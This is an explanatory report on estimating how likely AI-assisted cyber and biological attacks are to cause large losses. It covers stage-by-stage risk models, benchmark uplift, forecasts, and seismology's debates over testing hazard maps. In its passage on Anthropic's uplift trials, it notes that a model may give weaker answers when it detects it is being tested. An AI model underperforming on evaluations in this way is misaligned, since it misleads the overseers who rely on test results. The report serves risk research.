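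A list of steps can also leave out the most important influences on losses, such as changes in how criminals and companies behave. More criminals may take up a method once it becomes profitable, and companies may spend more on defence once they start losing money. Experts can allow for both, at least roughly, when they are asked for total losses, but not when they are asked only whether an attacker could get past one defence. If experts agree on every step but still disagree about the total, they disagree about the structure of the model, and averaging their answers to the narrow questions would hide that.

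Asking the same experts to estimate both the individual steps and the overall rate would reveal any inconsistency. Suppose that their estimates of the steps for source C imply 0.03 attacks a year, but they say 0.003 when asked for the rate directly. The analyst should ask them why the direct estimate is ten times lower, rather than simply average the two. The experts may be allowing for a defence that the model omits, in which case the model needs another step. If they can't name such a defence, the analyst should keep both figures as branches of the logic tree and report the gap.

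## Two test cases: AI-assisted cyber attacks and AI-assisted biological attacks

Researchers have taken the step-by-step approach furthest for cyber attacks, which leave repair bills, insurance claims and police reports. They have also tried it on biological attacks, which have left almost no record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that little research quantifies the risks of advanced AI, and that developers lack specific guidance on how to present such estimates.

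### Nine models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The models range from amateurs sending deceptive emails to a state's best hackers spying on another government. Those in between cover ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment, and sabotage of infrastructure.

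Every model estimates the expected damage per year using the method of Murray and colleagues, which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success took the most work to estimate. The researchers divided each attack into stages with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things hackers try to achieve during an intrusion. They generally kept a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack, and estimated its chance of success given that the earlier stages had succeeded. In the figures that Anterola and colleagues reproduce for ransomware against small firms, attackers get into the network 60% of the time and then run their software 50% of the time. The remaining five stages have chances of 70%, 65%, 90%, 85% and 80%, and multiplying all seven gives an 8.4% chance that an attack succeeds.

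Suppose 50 gangs each attack 100 small firms a year, and each successful attack costs the victim $500,000. The 5,000 attempts then produce about 420 successes and $210 million in expected damage.

For attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues took their inputs from government and police data, security companies and past cases, and had an expert review each model. They tested this review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one model, after warning the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For one stage, they had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and fairly large errors.

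The loss record covers successful attacks much better than attempts, because criminals do not publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. An analyst who only wants the rate of damaging attacks can count successes. The SaferAI researchers needed to separate the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds, because AI might change one without changing the other.

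### From benchmark scores to attack rates

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. For each input, experts considered a task of a given difficulty and estimated the value the input would take if attackers had an AI model that could reliably solve that task but none harder.

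Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had asked this question about a single stage, in which a criminal group creates working malware. The group's chance of success was 25% without AI. The experts' answers implied a chance of 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If no other input changed, expected damage would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 in the second. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the responses of two people who had misread the question.

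The benchmark tasks are only weakly related to some of the crimes. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive, yet the nine models show the largest uplift from then-current AI in amateur email fraud. The explanations for that estimate mention AI's skill at writing personalised emails, so the estimate must have come mainly from general knowledge about AI rather than the benchmark score.

The mapping also ends at the hardest task, so two AI models that solve every task get the same risk estimate, even if one is far more capable. AI models have nearly reached that point on Cybench. The best score was about 55% when SaferAI ran its calculations in October 2025. By July 2026 it was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as too easy to be useful.

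The model of ransomware against small firms has ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence for each. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine agreed to take part. They answered once, discussed their differences and answered again. This took a long time, and the researchers were able to do it for only one of the nine models.

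### Simulated experts

For the other eight, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. They gave each one an invented professional profile and the same questions to reason through. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were often lower, by as much as 70%. If all three quantities were 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

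As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts' estimates of total risk extended further toward very large values. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern. They also varied less than the humans' did, possibly because all five simulated experts were profiles of a single language model. These differences make the simulated estimates seriously weak for calculating exceedance probabilities, because billion-dollar losses come from the upper end of the distribution.

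Then-current AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The expected damage fell in the other two, which covered espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts explained that unreliable AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way. The researchers also identified a statistical cause. The estimates without AI were skewed toward high values, while the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges.

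For example, suppose that 90% of attacks cost 1 million dollars and 10% cost 50 million, so the mean is 5.9 million. If a simulated expert thinks that AI raises the typical loss to 1.2 million and gives a narrow range around that figure, the mean falls to about 1.2 million, an 80% drop, even though the expert thinks AI makes the typical attack more costly.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and think the models are more useful for setting priorities and judging the direction of a change. They are right about the numbers but may trust the direction too much, since a narrow range can turn an increase into a decrease.

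### A 500-billion-dollar baseline

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from the total annual cost of cybercrime without AI and dividing it among ten kinds of attack. The total comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures on security spending. They estimated about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion.

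Anterola and colleagues set most of the other inputs themselves:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Annual harm without AI | $500 billion | Outside study |
| Division among ten kinds of attack | $12–100 billion each | Set by the researchers to add up to the total |
| Average damage per success | $10,000 to $10 billion | Set by the researchers |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2–20% | Set by the researchers |
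| Success of the extra attempts against large firms | 60% | Tests on a simulated network |
| Success of the other extra attempts | 0.1–30% | Set by the researchers |
| Exposure if only vetted customers have access | 0.1–9% of public access | Set by the researchers |

For ransomware against large firms, "Exceedance probabilities for AI misuse" assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 5,000 more with it. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs 4 million dollars, AI adds 12 billion dollars in damage a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, AI adds 67.9 billion if the public can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026. That total would fall to 13.6 billion if yearly damage without AI were 100 billion, and rise to 135.8 billion if it were 1 trillion.

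About 73% of the added harm comes from common frauds and simple intrusions, although the researchers chose the division that produces this result. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help, which they admit is least realistic for common attacks. If better defences prevented three quarters of the harm from those attacks, the total would fall to 30.7 billion.

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview tried ten times to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company and succeeded six times. With ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, and it doesn't include uncertainty about how closely the simulation resembles a real company. Multiplying the probabilities for SaferAI's stages gave 8.4%, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the two figures differ sevenfold although they estimate roughly the same quantity.

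AI can explain only a little of that gap. At least three of SaferAI's seven stage estimates match its figures for attackers without AI, so one would expect their product to be lower. But Anterola and colleagues assume that half of such attacks on large firms succeed even without AI. The two estimates also involve different victims and attacker goals, but a sixfold difference between estimates for human attackers still suggests that nobody has a firm figure for the success rate, even though the data on cyber attacks are better than the data on biological attacks.

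### From expected harm to an exceedance curve

Murray and colleagues want the probability that a year's cyber damage will exceed a given sum, but their simulation calculates only the expected annual damage for each draw of the inputs. The spread of the results therefore reflects uncertainty about the average year and, as they explain, leaves out chance variation from year to year.

Suppose an attack costs exactly 1 billion dollars and occurs on average once in 50 years. If the experts knew both figures perfectly, every draw would give an expected harm of 20 million dollars a year. The simulation would then show no chance of exceeding 100 million, even though each year would have a 2% chance of a billion-dollar loss.

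Anterola and colleagues give a single figure for each input and vary the baseline and a few other assumptions, instead of simulating uncertainty in the inputs. Their estimated loss ranges from 13.6 to 135.8 billion dollars depending on the baseline, but they assign no probability to any particular loss.

Neither work includes a size distribution for single events. Anterola and colleagues' figures for ransomware against large firms imply 25,000 successes a year without AI, at an average of 4 million dollars. The total of 100 billion dollars is compatible with very different rates of extreme losses. The last three rows of this table assume a power law with that average:

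| How losses vary | Losses above $1 billion, per year | Five-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every loss is $4 million | 0 | 0% |
| Tail exponent of 3 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| Tail exponent of 2 | 0.1 | 39% |
| Tail exponent of 1.5 | 1.2 | Over 99% |

Taken literally, the baseline for the most destructive attacks contains six successful attacks on critical infrastructure a year, averaging $3 billion each, and 1.2 national-scale attacks a year, averaging $10 billion each. Anterola and colleagues warn that these are not verified counts of events. Such placeholders work in an expected-harm model as long as the product of rate and loss is right, but an exceedance curve needs the rate and the loss to be right separately. The $500 billion also includes what companies spend on protection, which does not belong on the curve because it is not a loss from any event.

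SaferAI's researchers write that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, that someone should model that tail separately, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss. They would first need to change the curves they fit to damage, because those have a fixed upper limit.

Data on extreme cyber losses exist, but the International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that these losses had quadrupled in size since 2017, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If every large loss had grown fourfold and the tail exponent were 1.5, a curve fitted to the older losses would understate the rate of billion-dollar events by a factor of eight.

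The other missing input is the dependence between events. The basic unit in SaferAI's models is an attack on one target, but a single campaign may reach thousands. If one gang attacked 200 firms at a cost of 6 million dollars each, the models would give the right expected harm but count 200 moderate losses instead of one loss of 1.2 billion dollars.

Other links between events affect the average too. SaferAI's models do not account for easier attacks possibly attracting more attackers. If AI doubled the success rate and this doubled the number of attackers, damage would quadruple. Anterola and colleagues add up the ten kinds of attack as though they were separate, although passwords stolen in one kind of attack often make another kind possible.

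An analyst could turn SaferAI's models into an exceedance estimate with a two-layer simulation, which Murray and colleagues mention as a possible extension. The outer layer would draw inputs, including a tail exponent and the chance that one flaw exposes many firms. The inner layer would use those inputs to simulate five years of individual campaigns and record the largest loss. The five-year exceedance probability would be the share of simulated periods with a loss above $1 billion. Insurers and investigators hold at least some of the data this would require for ordinary extortion.

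### Why the method stalls on biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same multiplication for biological attacks, using casualties instead of dollars, but did not reach a number. They consider the modern record of sophisticated biological attacks effectively empty. The anthrax letters of 2001 were costly enough to count toward source C, but they provide little evidence about attacks meant to kill many thousands.

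They find these inputs missing:

| Missing input | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Hardly any on record, so they assign no value |
| Chance of success without AI | Nobody has observed a complete success |
| Casualties per successful attack | Only hypothetical cases, so they assign no value |
| Uplift from AI at each stage | No published expert study covers every stage, starts from an explicit baseline and has acceptance across companies |
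| A test of the whole process | Existing tests are too easy, cover only some stages or belong to one company |
| Dependence between stages | Experts have not settled how success at one stage affects the next, or how many alternatives attackers have |

This is mostly the first kind of non-estimable rate, where there is too little data. Experts could estimate several of the missing values, but nobody could check their estimates against past attacks.

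There is plenty of evidence about what AI models know, but much less about complete attacks. On a test of practical virology problems, the best models scored about 52% in 2026, and human experts about 22%. In 2024, the research organization RAND reported on an exercise in which teams planned attacks with or without a language model. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

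In Anthropic's own trials, access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores on written plans by 1.82, and access to Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. Anthropic's evaluators judged the next version, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn against reading a trend into these figures. The samples were small, Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and a model may give weaker answers when it detects that it is being tested.

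Knowledge may matter less than it seems because an attack has to succeed at every stage. If people already succeed at planning 90% of the time, perfect help with planning can raise their overall chance by only a ninth. The hardest stages involve physical materials and hands-on skill, where chatbots have helped less. Anterola and colleagues regard this protection as temporary. Automated laboratories and specialised design software are weakening it, and attackers may have several ways past some of the barriers.

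They can at least describe the threshold they would like to set. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. Developers would have to act if the result at the 90th percentile exceeded a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success, and the increase came from the hardest stages. This rule doesn't need a baseline rate, so it can't supply an exceedance probability, since doubling a rate of once in 10,000 years counts as the same uplift as doubling a rate of once in 50 years.

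### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

Other researchers do give numbers. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they asked participants how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028.

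The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the baseline probability at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several stated abilities. One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which models may already be able to do, judging by recent scores. Over five years, the two annual figures give probabilities of 1.5% and 7.3%.

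Unlike the cyber models, these forecasts give the probability of passing a stated threshold in a stated period. But they provide only one point on the exceedance curve, which is not enough to calculate the probability of an epidemic with a million deaths.

A forecast for one point on the curve still limits the other points. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost more than a billion dollars, so if all such epidemics were deliberate and involved AI, source C's rate would have to be at least as high as the forecast. In the three-source model, a rate of 0.3% a year gives a five-year total of 14%, and 1.5% gives 19%. However, "human-caused" epidemics can also include laboratory accidents, and some deliberate attacks would not use AI. The rate of misuse could therefore be lower than the forecast, by an amount that can't be worked out from the headline figures.

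The forecasts come from judgement and can barely be checked against the historical record. If the rate were 0.3% a year, the probability of a century without such an epidemic would be 74%; at 1.5%, it would be 22%. A century without one would therefore favour the lower rate by only a little over three to one. To arrive at the fivefold increase, the forecasters reasoned from a test score to a real-world change, as SaferAI's experts did, but they estimated the outcome directly instead of stage by stage.

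New evidence seems to affect such forecasts. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether access to language models helped beginners do molecular biology in a real laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after respondents learned the results and saw one another's forecasts. Because respondents saw both, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the trial results and how much from the wish not to be an outlier. The trial tested AI models from mid-2025, so its results describe the help that attackers could get then.

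Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the forecasting study, has also worked on using such trials to estimate terrorism risk. As Murray and colleagues describe it, he starts from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a dangerous virus, and estimates how much more likely that would make an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

The result depends heavily on what fraction of capable people would attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial measures. Suppose there are a million science undergraduates, so a rise of ten percentage points gives 100,000 more people the skill. If one in 10 million of them attempted an attack each year, there would be 0.01 extra attempts a year. If one in 100,000 did, there would be one. A better trial could show whether 100,000 or 20,000 people gain the skill, but it would not narrow the hundredfold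 range in the attempt rate.

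## Whether an exceedance estimate can be tested

The calculation will produce a probability whatever attempt rate an analyst chooses for biological attacks. Anyone who has to act on that probability will want to know how to tell if it is wrong. Seismologists have argued about this for decades, and a few think governments should stop using Cornell's method.

### Destructive earthquakes in places mapped as safe

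Japan's 2010 hazard map gave the Tohoku area less than a 0.1% chance of strong shaking within 30 years, a rate of at most once in 30,000 years. An offshore magnitude 9 earthquake caused such shaking in March 2011. It also set off a tsunami that overtopped 10-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died.

In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) trace the mistake to a pattern in older records. Magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to occur only where young sea floor slides quickly beneath another plate, and the sea floor off Tohoku did not fit that description. The mappers assumed that neighbouring segments of the trench would not break together, but five of them did. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already contradicted the pattern, and geologists had found evidence of a large tsunami at Tohoku in the year 869, but the mappers had not yet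 taken account of either.

Other destructive earthquakes struck areas mapped as low hazard in China in 2008 and Haiti in 2010. In Christchurch, New Zealand, an earthquake in 2011 shook the ground harder than the map predicted for the next 10,000 years. *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017) argues that later earthquakes are the only real test of a hazard map, and concludes that the method does not work because too many destructive earthquakes have struck places rated as low risk. Musson had written that analysts had successfully applied the method in countless studies. Mulargia, Stark and Geller suspect that he counted a study as a success if the client accepted it.

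However, a list of disasters is weaker evidence against hazard maps than it looks. If a map correctly gives each of 1,000 independent places a 0.1% chance of strong shaking, there is a 63% chance that at least one will shake strongly, and critics will notice that one. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons using only the large earthquakes that happened are biased against the maps.

*Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (Vanneste, Stein and colleagues, 2018) simulates shaking histories for an area and compares them with a hazard map built from the same parameters. On average, the simulated shaking agreed with the map, but single histories varied widely, and rare large earthquakes caused much stronger shaking than the map showed. Even a correct map would therefore sometimes appear wrong when compared with a single history.

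In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) object to how the critics tested Japan's map. The critics compared it with the locations of earthquakes since 1979 that killed ten or more people. But the map gives the probability of strong shaking at each place, and Hanks and his co-authors argue that the critics confused the occurrence of earthquakes with the hazard from shaking. Deaths also depend on how many people live nearby and how well their houses withstand shaking.

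These replies work well against the list of disasters but less well for Tohoku. The mappers had ruled out the kind of earthquake that happened, so their model of the source was wrong even if the timing was also unlucky. The error was in the inputs, since Cornell's sum would have worked with a larger maximum magnitude, but that made no difference to people using the map.

Stein and Friedrich (2014), in *How much can we clear the crystal ball?*, add that mapmakers do not attribute such events to luck. Italian mapmakers updated their 1999 map after it missed an earthquake in 2002. A lottery commission does not change its odds when somebody wins, but it knows those odds, while mapmakers have to estimate theirs. An analyst who began with several weighted rates should change the weights after a surprise, even if luck played a part. The main danger is that people will then count the earthquake as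 evidence that the new map works, although the map was drawn to fit it.

### Whether the assumptions are false

In 2002, Castaños and Lomnitz questioned whether probabilistic hazard analysis was science, arguing that its data were inadequate and its logic defective. Mulargia and colleagues make this argument in more detail. The method assumes a Poisson process, in which the time since the last earthquake does not affect the expected wait for the next. Real earthquakes cluster, and the expected wait grows as time passes without one. Analysts remove aftershocks to make the record fit the assumption, but they define a main shock as whatever their procedure leaves behind, and the remaining earthquakes still do not fit a Poisson process. Mulargia and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the results where lives are at stake.

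Even if their description of earthquakes is right, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a false assumption matters only as far as it changes the estimate. Clustering does change the estimate, as the example of a leaked AI model showed, but an analyst can correct for this by modelling the clusters.

They also criticize the characteristic-earthquake model, which many hazard studies use but Cornell's method does not require. They had criticized comparisons of the two models for Japan's Nankai trench, and *Comments on ‘Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?’* (2018) replies that this work was meant to see whether reasonable hazard estimates were possible without the characteristic model.

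Stein and Friedrich point out that analysts must still assume an earthquake's size if they design for the largest one expected in an area without estimating its probability, as some critics would prefer. They add that preparing for that earthquake without considering how rare it is can waste money. This approach would also have failed at Tohoku, because the experts thought the largest possible earthquake was much smaller than the one that occurred.

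### Whether a single future has a probability

The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark raise a more basic objection in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2012). They examine a U.S. Geological Survey forecast that gave a probability of 0.7 ± 0.1 for a large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay area within about 30 years. We can check the probability of rolling a two by rolling the die many times, but we can't repeat the next 30 years in San Francisco. In a passage that Stein and Friedrich quote, Freedman and Stark write, "Probability is a property of a model". They see little reason to believe the probabilities from an untested model.

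Musson answered by imagining the same year in 100,000 parallel universes and counting those in which ground shaking exceeded a given level. He proposed simulating these universes on a computer. Mulargia and colleagues call the argument circular, because the simulation assumes that earthquakes are random in the way dice rolls are. They are right that simulation adds no evidence. A million simulated runs of the three-source model would return the 13% chance of a billion-dollar loss that its assumed rates already imply.

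A better reply is that the probability is how strongly an analyst should believe something, given the evidence. Governments need such a judgement to decide how strong to make a bridge, even if earthquakes follow no random process. But the judgement still needs testing, since beliefs can be badly wrong.

Marzocchi and Jordan argued in 2014 that researchers can test such beliefs against frequencies. Before looking at the results, the researchers must choose a set of observations they regard as exchangeable, such as the yearly shaking at many similar sites. Observations are exchangeable if, after allowing for known differences, the researchers have no reason to expect an event in one more than in another. If the model implies exceedances in 10% of these observations and they occur in 40%, something is wrong with the model, whatever its author means by probability. For AI misuse, it is hard to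 find a large enough set of exchangeable observations that includes catastrophes.

### What recorded shaking shows

Seismologists have tested hazard maps by pooling sites. If a map shows the shaking with a return period of T years, and the record covers t years, the expected share of sites where the shaking exceeded the map is

f = 1 − e^(−t/T)

*Do PSHA maps overpredict or are there shaking deficits in the historic record?* applies this formula to California, using records that cover 162 years. Over that time, shaking should have exceeded the mapped level at about 29% of sites on a map with a 475-year return period, and at about 6% on a map with a 2,475-year return period. The records contain 46,502 observations of shaking from 62 earthquakes, according to Temblor's *Earthquake hazard maps may overestimate shaking dangers*.

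Testing the method requires the whole distribution of exceedances, not a direct match at one site. Beauval (2010) explains that the strongest shaking recorded in 475 years can be above or below the level with a 475-year return period.

Pooled tests have mostly found that hazard maps overstate the danger, whereas critics after the Tohoku earthquake worried mainly that maps understated it. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, report that maps for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France all appear to predict more shaking than was historically observed. In simulations, the observed shaking was equally likely to be above or below the prediction. If the five comparisons were independent, all five maps would overpredict by chance one time in 32.

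Hazard models predict acceleration or velocity, while old records describe what people felt and what fell down. Salditch and colleagues traced much of the apparent overprediction to the equations that convert one into the other. Salditch, Stein and colleagues (2024) found no evidence of systematic problems with hazard mapping, according to their conference summary, *Why Seismic Hazard Models Appear to Overpredict Historical Shaking Observations*. A test of an AI misuse model would face a similar problem if the model predicted losses in dollars and the incident database recorded only labels such as "minor" and "severe".

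Instrumental records avoid the conversion problem but are shorter. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* pooled data from 143 stations operating over about fifty years. With few exceptions, the three models performed about equally well, even though their maps looked different. All three tended to predict too many exceedances at the shortest return period but were compatible with the data at longer ones.

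Compatibility at the longer return periods is weak support, because there were few exceedances to compare. If every station had run for the full fifty years, the total would be 7,150 station-years. Shaking with a 50-year return period should then have occurred about 143 times, but shaking with a 2,475-year return period only about three times. A model that overstated the rate of the rarer shaking by a factor of two would be hard to detect.

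The result can also depend on the standard of success. Stein and colleagues suggest a skill score, as weather forecasters use. For N areas, let xᵢ be the strongest shaking observed in area i, pᵢ the map's prediction and rᵢ the prediction of a simple reference map, such as one with the same hazard everywhere. The score is

SS = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(xᵢ − rᵢ)²

A positive score means the map had less squared error than the reference. Suppose three areas experienced intensities of 5, 6 and 8, and the map predicted 5, 7 and 7. Its squared errors add up to 2. A reference map predicting 6 everywhere has squared errors adding up to 5, so the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

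*Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps* (Brooks, Stein and Spencer, 2016) checked Japan's maps against 510 years of shaking. The maps had smaller squared errors than uniform and randomly shuffled maps, but they did worse than both at predicting the share of sites where shaking would exceed the mapped level. Analysts therefore need to choose the measure before they see the results.

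The evidence does not justify abandoning the method, but it also does not show that the probabilities of very rare shaking are accurate. Renault (2017), who wrote *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results* as managing director of the Swiss nuclear operators' organization, says scientists accept that testing the results against data is very difficult, if not impossible. There is good reason to consider Cornell's method a consistent way of combining rates, but its reputation is not evidence for rates that nobody has been able to check.

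### The wait for one forecast

Suppose a team forecasts a 10% chance of a billion-dollar misuse incident in every five-year window. If the team is right, the chance of n successive windows without one is 0.9ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 29, so rejecting the forecast as too high would take 145 years without an incident.

| Forecast for each five-year window | Quiet windows needed to reject it at the 5% level | Years |
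|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 |
| 20% | 14 | 70 |
| 10% | 29 | 145 |
| 5% | 59 | 295 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 |

Even 145 years might not be enough to test the 10% forecast. If the true chance were 1% per window, there would still be a 25% chance of at least one incident in that time, and a single incident in 29 windows would not be surprising under that forecast.

An incident is much more informative than its absence. If two teams put the chance of an incident in a given window at 1% and 10%, one quiet window favours the lower forecast by only 1.1 to 1, and it takes 25 such windows to favour it by ten to one. A single incident favours the higher forecast by ten to one. An estimate that is much too low may therefore be exposed quickly, but only by a catastrophe it was meant to help prevent.

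Pooling can shorten this wait too. If 29 independent sites each had a 10% chance of strong shaking in five years, one five-year window without strong shaking at any of them would be enough to reject the forecasts as a group. Mulargia and colleagues make this argument about the Nankai trench, where testing the characteristic model on local earthquakes alone could take hundreds of years. They say ten years are enough if researchers use all the world's subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. However, this would test the model as a general rule, and a particular trench could still be an exception.

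Pooling also works poorly when one event affects many sites. Suppose 100 sites each have a 10% chance of strong shaking. If the sites are independent, about ten will shake. If a single earthquake would shake them all, the count will be either 0 or 100, and the 100 sites provide no more evidence than one.

There is only one world in which to observe a worldwide AI catastrophe, and dividing it into countries would not produce independent tests. Criminals in many countries use the same AI models to attack the same software, so a leak or a newly discovered flaw could affect all those countries in the same month. Pooling similar firms may still work for ordinary extortion, where most attacks hit one victim or a few, but it can't provide a hundred independent chances to observe a worldwide epidemic.

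Conditions would also not stay comparable for 145 years. If even the second five-year window is quiet, the original estimate may have been too high, or defences may have improved. Forecasting one year at a time, as the USGS did for Oklahoma, gives earlier feedback but does not make a rare event more frequent.

### Testing the common end of the curve

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe discussed the same problem for AI risk models. They considered validation and updating among the least technically developed parts of the field. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened, and nobody has documented the near misses well. Without such a check, a model can't be shown to be right, but waiting for the outcomes would defeat its purpose. The participants suggested several partial tests but did not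 resolve this dilemma.

The most direct partial test uses a lower threshold of harm. For source A (criminal extortion), 20 losses a year above 10 million dollars and a tail exponent of 1.5 imply about 3.2 expected losses above 100 million dollars in five years. If the exponent were really 1.0, the expected number would be about ten, and the original forecast would give only about a 1-in-600 chance of ten or more. The team could discover the error in its exponent within five years. Correcting it would raise the five-year probability of a loss above a billion dollars from 9.5% to 63%.

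This test can show that an extrapolation starts from the wrong place or has the wrong slope, but not that the slope stays the same up to a billion dollars. The forecast could pass every test at 100 million dollars and still omit rare losses with a different cause, such as runaway AI agents.

We also can't infer an estimate's error at a high threshold from its failure at a low one. Todowede's grid model predicted far too many small disturbances but underestimated the 2019 blackout, so dividing every rate by the same factor could make the estimate for severe disturbances worse.

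### Testing the steps

Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing parts of a risk model with randomized trials of how much AI helps novices. Researchers can compare a trial's result with the model's estimate before using the result to update the model. If the estimate was that 40% of novices would complete a stage of an attack and only 20% did in the trial, correcting that input would halve the final rate, with everything else unchanged.

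Many such comparisons could show whether analysts' ranges are wide enough. Stein and colleagues cite research in which 20–45% of actual results fell outside ranges that were supposed to contain 98% of them. If a team's ranges for measurable steps missed that often, a government would have good reason to distrust the team's narrow range for an attack that nobody has observed.

But an estimate can be wrong even if each step in it is correct. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20 and ESRM20?* (2024) argues that Europe's earthquake hazard and risk models need testing as wholes, even though researchers have already tested the components. Suppose an attack has two stages, each with a 10% success rate. The chance of completing both is 1% if the stages are independent and 10% if the same people succeed at both. Testing each stage separately would give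 the same results in either case.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, which they think is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Checking these relationships soon becomes a large task, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. Longer trials that follow people through several stages would help, but they could not measure how many people would attempt a real attack or reveal a route the analyst had left out.

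### Back-testing on cybercrime

For cybercrime, an analyst can build a model from data up to a given year and check how well it predicts the next few years. This back-test can reveal errors that a trial would miss, such as a wrong estimate of the number of attackers or a failure to include defenders' reactions. Participants in the workshop considered historical data useful for this but warned that sources differ greatly in their estimates of damage.

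A model's score can therefore depend on which losses count. The worldwide estimate used by Anterola and colleagues was about thirty times the losses reported to the FBI. The two figures cover different territory and costs, but an analyst reconciling them must also decide how many losses went unreported, and that decision could make the model's forecast look much too high or much too low.

A back-test is also too easy to pass if the analyst already knows what happened. Stein and colleagues point out that tests using earthquakes from before a map's publication favour the map, because its makers knew about them. Adding detail until a model fits every past event can make its predictions worse, since some of the detail only fits chance features of the record. Stein and colleagues recommend that mapmakers publish the rules for testing along with the map, and that other groups run tests too.

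Marzocchi and Zechar stress that researchers build long-term earthquake forecasts very differently from how they run systematic prediction experiments. A forecast for official use has to include the best available judgement, while an experiment needs fixed rules and a result that can count against the model. A team estimating AI misuse could do both by freezing a copy of its model for testing while continuing to improve the version that officials use.

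A good back-test on extortion would support the estimated rate of moderate losses and perhaps some of the assumptions about how criminals respond, but not an estimate for biological attacks, which involve different people and obstacles. It also might not show how much harm AI adds. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may eventually be able to measure that only by recruiting people for trials.

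### Comparing independent models

Participants in the workshop increasingly agreed that the field needs several models of each risk. Confidence should rise if teams that start from different assumptions reach similar estimates, and any disagreement can show which assumption needs attention. Two models of cyber attacks gave success rates that differed sevenfold, and that difference was a more useful warning than either result alone.

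Agreement is less reassuring when the teams share their evidence or beliefs. Todowede reports that the British grid operator's official model also gave far more falls below 49.5 Hz than the record contains. Someone comparing the two models would have seen some support for both, although both disagreed with the record. Before 2011, several teams of Japanese seismologists might have agreed that a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku was impossible.

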